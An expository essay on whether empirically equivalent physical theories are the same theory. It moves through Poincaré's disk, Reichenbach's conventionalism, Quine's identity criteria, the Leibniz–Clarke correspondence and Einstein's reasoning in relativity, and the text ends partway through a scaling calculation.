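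After papers by Schrödinger and Carl Eckart in 1926, physicists came to treat the two as one theory. Frost-Arnold and Magnus draw on a 1997 study by F. A. Muller, who found that Schrödinger's arguments did not prove this. In 1926 the two theories did not have the same observable consequences. Schrödinger's version also described unobserved particles as what Muller calls "tiny jelly-like lumps of vibrating charged matter". Physicists had to stop taking that description seriously before they could equate his theory with matrix mechanics. Less than a decade later, John von Neumann represented both approaches within a more general formalism, and the equation above comes from this later stage.

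Norton claims only that the conversion works for matrix mechanics "in suitably rich formulation". With that proviso the example supports him, but it also shows how easily physicists can accept a short proof of equivalence that proves less than they think. In 1926 they decided to treat matrix and wave mechanics, both still unfinished, as the same theory without having shown that they were, and this turned out to be a good way to develop them.

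### An undetectable dragon

Frost-Arnold and Magnus think that Norton's argument and Laudan and Leplin's both go wrong when people turn them into general rules. Both sides can accept that if two theories are truly empirically equivalent, they are one theory. A follower of Norton starts from the equivalence and concludes that there is only one theory. A follower of Laudan and Leplin starts from the fact that there are two and concludes that they cannot be truly equivalent. (Laudan and Leplin's own claim, that equivalence is defeasible, is milder than this.)

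The undetectable dragon in the garage shows what is wrong with both rules. By Norton's argument, the dragon is surplus. But if somebody invents a dragon detector a century from now, takes it to where the garage stood and finds a dragon, then there were two theories all along, and one of them was false. People can reasonably ignore this possibility only because the rest of what they know about the world counts against dragons, not because of the proof that the two theories make the same predictions.

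Frost-Arnold and Magnus conclude that the identical rivals response is reasonable only where there is good reason to adopt a sparse ontology that leaves out the disputed thing. A future instrument might detect absolute velocity, but only if there is such a thing. The theories' equivalence gives physicists a reason to consider removing absolute velocity, but they have to decide on other grounds whether to do so.

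They offer two conditions to help with the decision, though they doubt that there is an exact rule. People should not treat two theories as one if future observations will distinguish them (the future discriminability condition), or while the disputed thing is helping scientists develop the theory (the heuristic utility condition). For example, physicists often posit a particle for theoretical reasons long before anyone can detect it. Taking the particle seriously may lead them to a better theory, even if the original theory never makes a testable claim about it.

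Newton could not see how to do mechanics without absolute velocity, so he had a heuristic reason to keep it. Those mid-nineteenth-century physicists who hoped to measure the earth's velocity through the ether had the other kind of reason. In their conclusion, Frost-Arnold and Magnus match the two conditions to these cases the other way round, apparently by mistake. They think that by 1905, when Einstein dropped absolute velocity, it was certainly time to do so.

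Sometimes only the second condition is useful. Quine imagined two manuals for translating an unknown language. Both fit everything its speakers do, but they disagree about what some of the sentences mean. He concluded that there is no fact about which manual is right. Nobody expects a future instrument to detect meanings, so his opponents have to show that meanings help explain something, as the philosopher Jerrold Katz tried to do.

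### Can the future guide a decision now?

Nobody in 1905 could check what later instruments would find. That alone doesn't make the first condition useless, because we can judge what is likely to be detected, just as we use a forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella. The prospects of detecting neutrinos were good before anyone could do it, while the prospects of detecting absolute velocity are poor.

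But physicists base such forecasts on their current theories, which, as Laudan and Leplin pointed out, may change. The forecasts are fairly reliable about improvements to existing instruments, but much less reliable about discoveries that overturn the physics behind them, such as one that would bring absolute velocity back into physics.

Frost-Arnold and Magnus write that if future technology can detect absolute motion, it is a mistake even now to treat disagreements about it as merely verbal. They also write that Einstein's response was appropriate given what people knew at the time. Both statements can be true if "appropriate" means reasonable, because a physicist can have good reasons to treat two theories as one and still turn out to be wrong.

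Usefulness is no easier to judge in advance. In 1926 nobody could be sure that treating wave and matrix mechanics as one theory would be useful. It can also be useful to posit something that doesn't exist. James Clerk Maxwell used mechanical models of the ether, which physicists later abandoned, to develop his theory of electromagnetism. Scientists can still use the second condition to decide what to work on, because they can pursue an idea without believing it. But the arbitrariness argument is about belief, and usefulness gives a physicist little reason to believe that v has a true value.

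The prospect of detecting absolute velocities has more to do with belief, and physicists' estimates of how likely detection is will depend on which new theories they take seriously. For example, Frost-Arnold and Magnus say that David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics requires absolute velocities, so a physicist who thinks Bohm may be right has a reason not to reject them yet.

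## Do theories with the same predictions have the same meaning?

If empirically equivalent theories meant the same thing, nobody would need to guess what later instruments will detect. The logical positivists, a movement of philosophers and scientists centred on Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and 1930s, held that the meaning of a factual statement lies in the observations that would count for or against it, and that a statement on which no observation could bear has no factual meaning. This is the verifiability criterion. If it also holds for whole theories, empirically equivalent theories such as TN(0) and TN(v) are the same theory in different words, and the arbitrariness argument fails at step 1.

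The positivists' favourite example was the geometry of space, and it goes back to a story of Poincaré's.

### Poincaré's disk

In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré described an imaginary world whose inhabitants cannot discover its shape. In Acuña's version, physicists live on a flat disk that is warm at the centre and gets colder towards the edge, where it reaches absolute zero. Everything on the disk shrinks as it cools, including the physicists. If the disk has radius 1, a rod at distance r from the centre has 1 − r² times the length it would have at the centre. A rod that is one centimetre long at the centre shrinks to 0.19 centimetres at r = 0.9 and about 0.02 centimetres at r = 0.99.

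The physicists assume that their rods keep the same length everywhere, and they measure distances by laying rods end to end. The further out they go, the more rods they need. Adding up all the small stretches, they get a distance from the centre to r of

∫₀ʳ ds / (1 − s²) = artanh r = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

This is about 1.47 at r = 0.9, 2.65 at r = 0.99 and 3.80 at r = 0.999. Each time they get ten times closer to the edge, it grows by roughly 1.15. They never reach the edge, and they conclude that their world is infinite.

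Circles also measure too long for a flat surface. The circle at r = 0.9 measures 2π × 0.9 / 0.19, or about 29.8, which is 20 times its measured radius. On a flat surface it would be 2π, or about 6.3, times the radius. These are the results people would get on a hyperbolic plane, where a circle is always longer than 2π times its radius. They couldn't detect the mistake with light, because Poincaré supposed that rays on the disk bend and follow the paths that are shortest when measured with the rods.

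The physicists could detect ordinary cold, because brass shrinks more than glass and a rod can be insulated. The shrinking in the story must therefore come from an influence that acts on every material alike and that nothing can block. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics, later called this a universal force. The physicists can then say that space is hyperbolic and infinite, or that it is flat and finite and a universal force shrinks everything. No measurement favours either account. Poincaré concluded that they can choose a geometry only by convention, and that the same is true of us.

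Acuña objects that Poincaré could arrange the disk to fit both accounts because he made it up. Our world might not fit both.

### Reichenbach's equivalent descriptions

Reichenbach claimed in *The Philosophy of Space and Time* (1928) that the same choice exists in real physics. He held that, whatever geometry our instruments indicate, we can choose any other as the actual geometry and attribute the difference to a universal force. He called this theorem θ, but Mulder (2026) points out in *Conventionalism in general relativity?* that Reichenbach gave no proof of it.

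Reichenbach argued that before anyone can measure a length, somebody has to decide which object will serve as the unit and whether it stays the same length when moved. No experiment can check whether it does without relying on some other object, about which the same question arises. He called such decisions coordinative definitions. People who make different ones can describe the same facts, just as one person can give a footballer's height in metres and another in feet. He concluded that the flat and hyperbolic accounts of the disk are equivalent descriptions and neither is truer, not that the true geometry is unknown. He recommended setting universal forces to zero by definition. People can then find out the geometry by experiment, and the physicists on the disk would find that theirs is hyperbolic.

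Acuña quotes Norton, who compares universal forces to fairies in his garden who always hide on the other side of the tree. Norton would ignore the forces, and sees no more need to set their strength by definition than to set the colour of the fairies' wings.

The comparison with metres and feet is also weak, because switching to feet doesn't require believing in anything new, whereas switching to the flat account requires believing in a force, an edge and a centre. Reichenbach could call this a difference of wording only because he thought that claims about geometry have no content beyond what people can measure.

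### Why philosophers gave up the verifiability criterion

The criterion was hard even to state. If a statement is meaningful only when observation could prove it, laws of nature are meaningless. A law about all copper, for example, can't be proved this way because nobody can check every piece. In 1936 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer tried a weaker version, in which a statement is meaningful if, together with other premises, it entails an observation that those premises don't entail alone. But any statement can pass this test. For example, "the solar system is at absolute rest" passes with the added premise "if the solar system is at absolute rest, this apple is red". Together they entail that the apple is red, which the premise alone does not. Ayer tightened the rule ten years later, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that the new version was still far too permissive.

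Another problem is that single statements seldom have observable consequences of their own, as Duhem had noticed. Quine made this an objection to the positivists in 1951. In a passage that Norton quotes, Quine wrote that experience touches our beliefs only at the edges, and that no particular experiences are linked to particular statements in the interior.

Einstein had made a similar point in 1949, in an imaginary dialogue between Poincaré and Reichenbach that *Geometry as an object of experience* (2007) recounts. Reichenbach wants to test geometry with solid rods. Poincaré replies that real rods are not rigid, and that correcting for this requires physical laws that presuppose a geometry. A "non-positivist" then asks whether, if meaning is verifiability, geometrical statements have any meaning by themselves or only the finished physical theory does.

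A positivist can accept this and apply the criterion to whole theories, so that a theory's meaning is the full set of its observable consequences. *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination* (Adeel, 2015) sets out a contradiction that the philosopher Scott Soames found in combining this view with underdetermination. If TN(0) and TN(v) mean the same thing, either both are true or both are false. Because they contradict each other, they cannot both be true, so both are false. By the same reasoning, any theory with an incompatible but empirically equivalent rival is false, whatever the evidence for it, and if every theory has such a rival, no theory is true.

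Soames's own remedy is to let words change meaning from one theory to another. "At absolute rest" would then have different meanings in TN(0) and TN(v), so the contradiction between the two theories would be only verbal.

Even without the contradiction, the criterion treats too many theories as equivalent. Suppose one chemist believes in molecules, and another denies that they exist but expects every test tube to behave as if they did. According to the positivists' theory of meaning, the two chemists agree. Someone who wants to give up absolute velocity but keep molecules therefore needs a different argument, and defenders of Leibniz's principle say that their argument does not depend on that theory.

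### Quine's renaming test

In 1975 Quine proposed a test for whether two theories are the same, and it requires more than matching predictions. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the predictions stay the same, because neither word appears in reports of what people observe. The new book contradicts the old one, since in it electrons are made of atoms and molecules carry a negative charge. But most people would call it the same theory with two names switched, and Quine agreed. In a passage that Adeel quotes, Quine wrote that sameness requires "some relation stronger than empirical equivalence and weaker than logical equivalence".

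Quine counts two formulations as one theory if they are empirically equivalent and some systematic replacement of predicates turns one into a logical equivalent of the other. A whole phrase may replace a word, as long as it has the same number of blanks to fill ("heavier than" has two). Adeel thinks this criterion answers Soames, because theories with the same predictions still differ in meaning if no such replacement can reconcile them.

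By Quine's criterion, Newton's theory and all its rivals in van Fraassen's family are one theory. We can turn TN(0) into TN(v) by replacing "absolute velocity w" with "absolute velocity w + v" throughout and adjusting statements about staying in the same place to match. The claim that the solar system has absolute velocity zero then becomes the claim that it has absolute velocity v. The laws stay the same, as they do under any boost.

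Newton would hardly have accepted this. Quine imagined a reader who insists, "however perversely", that both textbooks use "molecule" in the same sense and disagree about what molecules are like. That is perverse if someone has only swapped two words, but a believer in TN(0) and a believer in TN(v) can agree about what "absolute rest" means and disagree about whether the solar system is at rest. A rule for translating one theory into the other doesn't show that this disagreement is only about words.

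Magnus (2003), in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, finds a mistake in one of Quine's examples, which is close to Poincaré's disk. In one theory space is infinite, and in the other it is finite and objects shrink as they move away from the centre. Quine claimed that finding the right replacement "presents no serious challenge". But the finite universe has a centre, a point unlike any other, and the infinite theory has no such point. They are therefore two theories by Quine's own criterion, even if nobody could ever find the centre.

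The position of the flat disk's centre is undetectable, like v. Every point of a hyperbolic plane is like every other, so a physicist who believes in the flat disk can put its centre anywhere and still fit all the measurements. The hyperbolic account has no such quantity.

Magnus also objects that the criterion merges theories that philosophers have good reason to keep apart. It seems to make the curved spacetime of general relativity the same theory as a flat spacetime with universal forces. Yet philosophers such as Clark Glymour have argued that one is better confirmed than the other, which makes no sense if they are the same theory. This objection is less convincing, because Quine could reply that Glymour was comparing two wordings of one theory. And if the curved theory cannot express the flat distances that its rival posits, the two fail Quine's test for the same reason as the finite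 and infinite universes do.

In 1981 Quine tried a simpler device, which was to change the spelling of a disputed term in one of two conflicting theories so that both could be true. TN(0) might be about absolute velocity and TN(v) about "absolut" velocity. This removes the conflict between any two empirically equivalent theories, but someone who accepts both TN(0) and TN(v) believes in two undetectable velocities where Newton had one. According to Adeel, Quine later seems to have dropped the idea and held that only one of the rivals is true.

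### Conventions without a theory of meaning

Poincaré's conventionalism does not depend on the verifiability criterion. Magnus reads him as refusing to make any claims about absolute space because nobody could distinguish the two universes, not because claims about them mean the same. Dürr and Ben-Menahem (2022), in *Why Reichenbach wasn't entirely wrong, and Poincaré was almost right*, distinguish this view from Reichenbach's and defend it as a selective anti-realism. A conventionalist of this kind can be a realist about electrons but denies that claims about the geometry of space are true or false in their own right. Agreeing on a convention does not make it true either. In *Conventionalism*, Ben-Menahem describes the aim of the view as stopping people from ascribing truth where they shouldn't.

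Conventionalists don't have to accept permanent ignorance, as agnostics do, or trust simplicity as a guide to truth. But wanting to avoid ignorance is no reason to think there is nothing to know. Conventionalism is more attractive if physics offers several good geometries that translate into one another.

According to Mulder (2026), in *The spacetime/matter-dichotomy in the early universe*, the conventionalist needs rival models that represent the same phenomena, can be formally translated into each other, and conflict in more than wording. Reichenbach's version arguably fails the last requirement, because if geometry means no more than what people measure, the models differ only in wording.

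### How much freedom does relativity leave?

Weatherall and Manchak (2013), in *The Geometry of Conventionality*, asked whether a universal force could do what Reichenbach wanted and still behave like a force. Their model for a force is the electromagnetic field, which at each point determines the force on a charged particle as a linear function of its velocity, so the force for a sum of two velocities is the sum of the forces for each.

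In Newtonian gravitation, such a force can compensate for a change in which motions count as unaccelerated. If all distances and durations stay fixed, then for any standard of unaccelerated motion compatible with them, exactly one force field of this kind gives bodies the same paths as before. For example, a physicist can say either that gravity pulls the planets off their natural paths or that the planets move freely through a curved spacetime.

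In relativity the distances and durations already fix which motions are unaccelerated, so anyone who wants a different standard has to change them too. Weatherall and Manchak considered a new geometry that multiplies all lengths and times by a factor Ω, which varies from place to place much as the shrinkage does on Poincaré's disk. A particle that moves freely in the old geometry accelerates in the new one, and the universal force has to supply an acceleration of

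[ξ(ξ·∇Ω) − ∇Ω] / Ω³

where ξ is the particle's velocity through spacetime in the old geometry and ∇Ω describes how Ω changes from place to place. The velocity appears twice in the first term and not at all in the second, so no linear rule gives the right answer for every velocity. To prove this, Weatherall and Manchak take two velocities at one point, add them, and rescale the sum so that it is a possible velocity too. Linearity gives one value for the force and the formula gives another.

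Reichenbach's own recipe, which defines the force as the difference between the two geometries, also fails. In one of Weatherall and Manchak's examples, the two geometries agree all along a particle's path, so the force there is zero, yet the particle accelerates. They do not think they have refuted conventionalism, because a more complicated field, which uses the velocity twice, always works. But they think this is a lot to postulate for the sake of a free choice of geometry.

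Dürr and Ben-Menahem object to the assumptions of the proof. They ask why the alternatives should differ only by a scale factor, why they should all be of the kind that Einstein used, and why a universal influence has to be a force in the standard sense. Mulder replies that only the last objection can save theorem θ. The first two would allow more geometries, but Reichenbach claimed that any geometry can replace any other, and a longer list would still include the pairs for which the replacement fails. As for the last objection, Reichenbach would probably have denied that the influence must be a standard force, and Rudolf Carnap, another leading positivist, preferred to call it a "universal effect". Tasdan and Thébault (2023), in *Spacetime Conventionalism Revisited*, rebuild the position on effects of this broader kind. They consider five versions and, by Mulder's account, reject three.

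A conventionalist who follows Poincaré does not need theorem θ, because one good rival to general relativity is enough. Mulder points to teleparallel gravity, which has the same observable consequences as general relativity but attributes gravity to torsion, a kind of twist in spacetime, rather than curvature. Torsion is not a force in Weatherall and Manchak's sense, so their proof does not rule this theory out.

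Such equivalences can fail when physicists add to a theory. Mulder examines a family of modified theories of gravity that cosmologists use to model the early universe. These theories contain an extra field that looks like part of the curvature of spacetime in one formulation and like matter in another, and some physicists conclude that the line between spacetime and matter is conventional. But the two formulations match exactly only when the theory includes no other matter. When Mulder adds the Higgs field, using the standard methods of model building, they match only approximately.

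## How did Leibniz and Einstein argue from indistinguishable to identical?

A conventionalist keeps Newton's theory and settles the velocity of the solar system by agreement, whereas Leibniz wanted a theory in which there is no such velocity. Spekkens turns Leibniz's reasoning into a rule for building theories. Suppose a theory implies that two scenarios differ in what exists, but that no observation could tell them apart, even in principle. Under this rule, physicists should reject the theory and replace it with one in which the two scenarios are the same. Spekkens sums this up as "the ontological identity of empirical indiscernibles".

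The theory under judgment determines both whether the scenarios differ and whether anyone could distinguish them. According to Newton's theory, a resting universe and a drifting one are different, but no experiment could distinguish them, so by Leibniz's principle we should reject the theory. If space exerted a drag on moving bodies, people could detect the drift, and the principle would give no reason to reject absolute velocity. The principle does not depend on the state of technology. It gave no reason to reject neutrinos even before anyone could detect them, because the theory implied that a good enough detector would.

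Both scenarios belong to a single theory, which is Newton's without any claim about the value of v. Anyone who rejects that theory also rejects every theory in van Fraassen's family. But the principle doesn't provide a replacement, and finding one was harder than Leibniz thought.

### Leibniz and Clarke

Leibniz made his case in an exchange of papers in 1715 and 1716 with Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and ally of Newton. In *Mr. Leibnitz's Third Paper*, he starts from the fact that every point of empty space is exactly like every other. If space exists in its own right, God had no reason to put all the bodies where they are rather than, for example, with east and west exchanged. But Leibniz held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. If space is only the order of bodies among themselves, the two arrangements are the same, and God had no choice to make. Leibniz argued in the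 same way that God could not have created everything a year sooner.

In *Dr. Clarke's Third Reply*, Clarke agreed that everything has a sufficient reason, but thought that God's will is reason enough when the options are equally good. He added that God still faces such choices on Leibniz's view. Even if space is only an order of bodies, God has to put three identical particles in the order a, b, c or the reverse.

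Clarke also argued that Leibniz's account had two absurd consequences. First, if God had put the earth, sun and moon where the most distant stars are, at the same distances from one another as now, they would still be in the same place. As it stands, this example is unfair to Leibniz, because astronomers could see the difference if the stars stayed put. Only a shift of the entire universe leaves every relation between bodies unchanged. In Clarke's second example, God moves the whole material world in a straight line. On Leibniz's view, it would not change its place, and nothing would feel a shock when God suddenly stopped it.

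In *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper*, Leibniz accepted the first half of this and called the supposed motion "a change without any change". He wrote that to suppose two indiscernible things is to suppose "the same thing under two names". In *Dr. Clarke's Fourth Reply*, Clarke answered with the example of a ship, much like Galileo's. A man in the cabin cannot tell whether the ship is moving, but Clarke argued that motion and rest are still different states with different effects, which the man would notice if the ship suddenly stopped.

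Leibniz replied in his fifth paper, which the Newton Project has transcribed, that motion does not depend on anyone observing it, but "it does depend upon being possible to be observed". People on the shore can watch the ship go by, but nobody could observe the whole universe moving. Leibniz concluded that where nobody could observe a change, there is no change.

Clarke complained in *Dr. Clarke's Fifth Reply* that Leibniz had still not answered the point about the sudden stop. Leibniz died in November 1716 without replying, but Newton's mechanics provides an answer. A passenger lurches when a ship stops because the ship slows down before the passenger does. If God changed every body's velocity by five metres per second in the same direction at the same moment, the distances between bodies would go on changing exactly as before. This follows from Newton's sixth corollary, that equal accelerations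 in the same direction do not affect how bodies move relative to one another. If God stopped some bodies before others, there would be a shock, but there would also be relative motion, which Leibniz accepted. Either way, Clarke had not found an effect of absolute velocity.

Spekkens takes the answer about the ship to show that Leibniz inferred identity from the impossibility of observing a difference. The paragraph containing that answer is less clear, because Leibniz ends it by saying that the opposite view presupposes absolute space, which he says he has already refuted by the principle of sufficient reason. So he may have thought that unobservable motion is unreal because there is no absolute space, rather than the reverse.

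### Two leaves and two universes

The same papers contain a different thesis, that no two individual things are exactly alike. Leibniz tells of a gentleman in the garden of Herrenhausen who thought he could find two leaves exactly alike. Princess Sophia challenged him to do it, and he ran about for a long time without success. Leibniz adds that two drops of water look different under a microscope.

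Clarke replied that God could make two drops exactly alike and that they would still be two. In his fifth paper Leibniz granted that such a pair would be two things and that supposing them is not absolutely impossible. But he argued that God would never create them, because God would have no reason to put one here and the other there. Clarke pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with "the same thing under two names".

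This thesis is about things within one universe, while the principle that Spekkens states is about two ways a universe could be. A Newtonian who believes that some atoms are exactly alike contradicts the thesis, but he doesn't violate the principle, because a universe with two atoms a metre apart is observably different from a universe with one. He would violate the principle only if he also claimed that swapping the two atoms would produce a different universe.

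The philosopher Lawrence Sklar suggested that by "indiscernible" Leibniz meant alike in all qualitative properties. On this reading, a universe shifted three metres to one side is probably indiscernible from the original, since all the points of space are alike. But a believer in absolute space could say that moving at five kilometres per second is a quality that a universe at rest lacks, which would make the two universes discernible. Spekkens objects that it is unclear what counts as a qualitative property, and that in the debate about motion Leibniz wrote about what people can observe. According to Spekkens, Sklar also concluded that Leibniz's argument makes sense only if "indiscernible" means indistinguishable by observation.

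### Newton's bucket

Newton hung a bucket of water from a rope, twisted the rope tightly and let go. At first the bucket turned while the water stayed still, and the water's surface was flat. Gradually the water began to turn too, and its surface curved up the sides, until the water was turning as fast as the bucket. Motion relative to the bucket cannot explain the curve, because the surface was flat when that motion was fastest and curved when the water and bucket were turning together.

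In Newton's mechanics, water at distance r from the axis stands higher than water at the centre by

h = ω²r² / 2g

where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At one turn per second, water ten centimetres from the axis stands about two centimetres higher. The formula contains the speed of rotation but no absolute velocity, so the water rises two centimetres whether or not the universe is drifting.

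Clarke applied the point to the whole universe. If everything rotated together, all the parts would be subject to a centrifugal force, and the sun's rotation would still affect it even if all other matter vanished. If Newton's theory is right, people can distinguish a rotating universe from one that does not rotate, so Leibniz's principle gives no reason to treat them as the same. The principle counts against absolute velocity but not absolute rotation. A defender of Leibniz therefore needs a theory in which bodies can rotate but there is no fact about how fast they are travelling through space.

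Leibniz wrote that nothing in Newton's discussion proved that space is real, but he granted that "an absolute true motion" differs from a mere change of relative position. He thought a body is truly moving if the immediate cause of the change is in that body. This threatens his own principle. If two bodies approach each other in empty space, the distance between them shrinks in the same way whichever of them contains the cause. Unless people can observe which body contains it, Leibniz has brought back the kind of unobservable difference he wanted to remove.

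In the late nineteenth century Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist, suggested that the water might curve because it rotates relative to the rest of the matter in the universe. If so, a rotation of everything together would have no effects. But Mach's suggestion is a new physical hypothesis that disagrees with Newton's theory about what would happen to a solitary sun, and it does not follow from Leibniz's principle.

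### The magnet and the conductor

Spekkens argues that Einstein used the principle three times in developing relativity, first at the start of the paper that introduced the special theory, *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Einstein 1905). There Einstein complains that the electrodynamics of his day led to asymmetries "which do not appear to be inherent in the phenomena". His example is a magnet and a loop of wire. If either moves relative to the other, a current flows in the wire.

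Take a rectangular loop with one side, 0.2 metres long, inside a magnetic field of 0.1 tesla, and the opposite side outside it. Suppose first that the magnet is at rest in the ether and the loop moves at 2 metres per second, so that the inner side cuts across the field. The field pushes on the charges in the moving wire. The push on each unit of charge is Bv, where B is the strength of the field and v is the speed, and over a length L this gives a voltage of

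BLv = 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04 volts

If the loop instead rests in the ether and the magnet moves the other way at the same speed, the charges are at rest, so the magnetic field does not push on them. But the area of the loop inside the field changes at a rate of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 square metres per second, and a changing magnetic field produces an electric field, which drives the charges round the loop. The voltage is 0.1 × 0.4, which is again 0.04 volts.

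The current was the same in both cases, but physicists gave it two different causes. They held that a moving magnet produced an electric field with its own energy, and that a magnet at rest produced none. The true cause therefore depended on whether the magnet or the conductor was moving through the ether.

Nobody could find that out from the current. If the earth carries a magnet and a wire together through the ether at 30 kilometres per second, across the field, then according to the old theory the wire's motion through the magnetic field produces 600 volts in it, and the electric field of the moving magnet produces 600 volts in the opposite direction. The two voltages cancel, so no current flows. In a 1920 essay quoted by Norton, Einstein recalled that the idea of "two, in principle different cases was unbearable for me". He was convinced that the cases differed only in the choice of viewpoint.

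Special relativity removed the ether as a standard of rest. Observers who move relative to each other divide the same electromagnetic field differently into electric and magnetic parts, and there is no further fact about whether an electric field is really there.

The example does not quite fit the principle as Spekkens states it, which requires the old theory itself to imply that no observation could tell the two cases apart. The theory did imply that the currents would be the same at low speeds, but many physicists expected experiments with light to reveal motion through the ether. (Hendrik Lorentz's version of the theory, in which such effects cancel, fits the principle better.) Einstein therefore needed the failure of those experiments as well as the reasoning about magnets. According to the philosopher Elie Zahar, Einstein's rule was to replace any theory that does not explain an observed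 symmetry as the result of a deeper one, whether or not the theory implies that the symmetry is perfect. Spekkens treats this rule as essentially the same as Leibniz's principle, but it applies to more cases, including this one.

### Gravity and acceleration

A one-kilogram weight sits on a spring scale in a closed room on the earth. Gravity pulls the weight down, the spring pushes back, and the scale reads 9.8 newtons. Now suppose the room is in empty space, far from any planet, and a rocket accelerates it at 9.8 metres per second squared. The spring has to push the weight with a force of 9.8 newtons to make it accelerate with the room, so the scale gives the same reading. In either room, a ball dropped from 1.2 metres reaches the floor after about half a second, whether it is made of lead or wood.

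Newton's theory counts these as different situations, because the first has a gravitational field and no acceleration, while the second has an acceleration and no field. The readings agree because the mass that determines how strongly gravity pulls on a body equals the mass that determines how hard it is to accelerate. Newton's theory does not explain why the two are equal. Einstein wrote in 1911 that the equal fall of all bodies was one of the most general facts known from observation, yet had no place in the foundations of physics.

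Einstein proposed to assume that the two rooms are "physically exactly equivalent", which makes the equal fall of all bodies "a matter of course". In the accelerating room, nothing pulls the lead and the wood down. They keep the speed they had when the experimenter let go, and the floor reaches both at the same time. Spekkens points out that Einstein called what the rooms have in common a "law of experience" and then drew a conclusion about what the rooms are. In a 1922 talk in Kyoto, Einstein traced the idea to a day in the patent office in Bern, when it struck him that a man in free fall would not feel his own weight.

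In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, there is no longer a fact about whether a body's weight comes from gravity or from acceleration. However, falling freely still differs from not falling freely, because a scale reads zero in a falling room and 9.8 newtons in the other two. Real gravity also still differs from acceleration over larger regions. Two balls falling side by side towards the earth draw slightly closer together, since each falls towards the earth's centre, but in an accelerating room they do not. The two situations are indistinguishable only if the gravitational field is perfectly uniform, or if the room is too small for anyone to notice that it isn't.

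Einstein's assumption was also bolder than Leibniz's principle. Newton's mechanics implies that no experiment with balls or springs could distinguish the two rooms, but physicists in 1911 had no settled theory of how gravity affects light. Einstein assumed that light too behaves the same way in both rooms. In the accelerating room, a beam crossing from wall to wall arrives slightly lower than it started, because the room speeds up while the light is travelling. He concluded that gravity bends light. In a room three metres wide the beam drops by less than the width of a proton, so he could not have reached this conclusion by observing that the rooms look the same. He inferred that the rooms are the same because they are alike in mechanics, and then that experiments with light must also give the same results in both.

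### The hole argument

Einstein wanted the equations of general relativity to hold in every coordinate system, a requirement called general covariance. In 1913 he thought he had found a reason why this was impossible. He imagined a region of spacetime with no matter, which he called the hole. He took a gravitational field G(x) that satisfies the equations, where x stands for the coordinates of a point, and changed the coordinates only inside the hole. In the new coordinates a different formula, G′, describes the same field, and G′ also satisfies the equations if they hold in every coordinate system.

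So far the field has only been relabelled. But, as the Einstein Papers Project explains, Einstein used the two descriptions of one field to construct two fields in one coordinate system. He applied the new formula to the old coordinates, which gives G′(x). Suppose that the field is strongest at the point with coordinate 5, and that the relabelling turns 5 into 6. In the old coordinates, G(x) is strongest at 5 and G′(x) is strongest at 6. Similarly, if a town renumbered its houses so that number 5 became number 6, a postman who used the new address list with the old door numbers would look for the family from number 5 at a different house.

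Both fields satisfy the equations and agree everywhere outside the hole. All the matter in the universe, together with the field around the hole, would then not determine the field inside it. Einstein would not accept that, so he gave up general covariance. The University of Pittsburgh's *Einstein's Hole Argument* (2023) lists four published versions, all from 1914.

Einstein took it back in a letter to the physicist Paul Ehrenfest on 26 December 1915. He now held that only coincidences are physically real, such as two particles meeting at the same place and time. He thought that all measurements come down to such coincidences, as when the hand of a clock meets a mark on the dial. The relabelling carries the particles along with the field, so every coincidence is preserved. If two particles meet where the field is strongest according to G(x), they also do so according to G′(x). Einstein concluded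 that the two solutions refer to exactly the same thing, because they agree on "all that is observable".

The premise here was about what anyone could ever measure, and nobody had compared two experiments. Einstein himself had counted G(x) and G′(x) as different. He gave up the idea that a point of spacetime has an identity of its own, apart from what happens there.

Of the three cases, this looks most like Leibniz's shifted universe, as philosophers noticed long ago. John Earman and Norton called the claim that such solutions represent one situation "Leibniz equivalence", and wrote that Einstein had tacitly rejected it while he accepted the hole argument. Spekkens thinks instead that Einstein believed in the principle all along, but did not see until 1915 that the two solutions were observationally the same. Einstein's letters only partly support this. In his letter to Ehrenfest, he first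 says that the hole argument fails because the coordinate system "signifies nothing real" and because two different fields cannot exist in the same region at once. He brings up the coincidences after that. He does not say there, or in a letter to his friend Michele Besso a week later, that he had once thought the two solutions would look different.

Spekkens also considers the new argument a decisive step towards the final theory, but the dates make this doubtful. According to the Einstein Papers Project, Einstein had already returned to generally covariant equations in papers of 1915 that do not explain what was wrong with the hole argument, and the letter to Ehrenfest is the earliest surviving statement of the argument from coincidences. He may have worked out that argument earlier without writing it down, but the surviving evidence fits just as well with the idea that he found the right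 equations first and then looked for the mistake in the hole argument.

### Did Einstein get the idea from Leibniz?

Spekkens thinks that he probably did, directly or through others. Einstein certainly knew about the dispute over absolute space. In his 1953 foreword to a book by Max Jammer, he wrote that Newton's decision in favour of absolute space had been the only possible one at the time, and that the resistance of Leibniz and Huygens was "intuitively well founded but supported by inadequate arguments". Spekkens suggests that Einstein was thinking of their failure to deal with the bucket. But Einstein wrote this 48 years after his first paper on relativity, so it is weak evidence of what he had read by 1905.

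The more promising route from Leibniz to Einstein is through Poincaré, who knew Leibniz's work well and contributed a note to an edition of the *Monadology* in 1880. Einstein read Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis* with two friends in Bern before 1905. Spekkens quotes a passage in which Poincaré imagines that everything in the universe becomes a thousand times larger overnight. Our rulers grow too, so we notice nothing, and Poincaré writes that it would be better to say nothing has happened.

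The passage closely resembles Leibniz, but it comes from *Science and Method* (1908), which is too late to have influenced special relativity, though the earlier *Science and Hypothesis* also denies absolute space. Poincaré credits the example to Delboeuf, not Leibniz. The example also works only for geometry. If the earth became a thousand times wider and kept the same mass, then by Newton's law gravity at its surface would fall to a millionth of its present strength, and the sleeper would notice when he got up.

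## Is identity the best explanation of indistinguishability?

Poincaré wrote that if the universe grew overnight, a sleeper would notice nothing because nothing would have happened. Spekkens defends Leibniz's principle in the same way. He thinks that if no observation could distinguish two situations, even in principle, the best explanation is that they are the same situation. Similarly, if two regular customers have the same face, voice and handwriting and never come in together, a shopkeeper would conclude that they are probably one person, although they might be twins.

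The example needs some repair, because the sleeper would notice weaker gravity if only lengths changed. Suppose instead that every length doubled and every mass became eight times larger, which would keep densities the same. By Newton's law, the acceleration that a body of mass M causes at distance r is proportional to M/r², and

8M / (2r)² = 2M / r²

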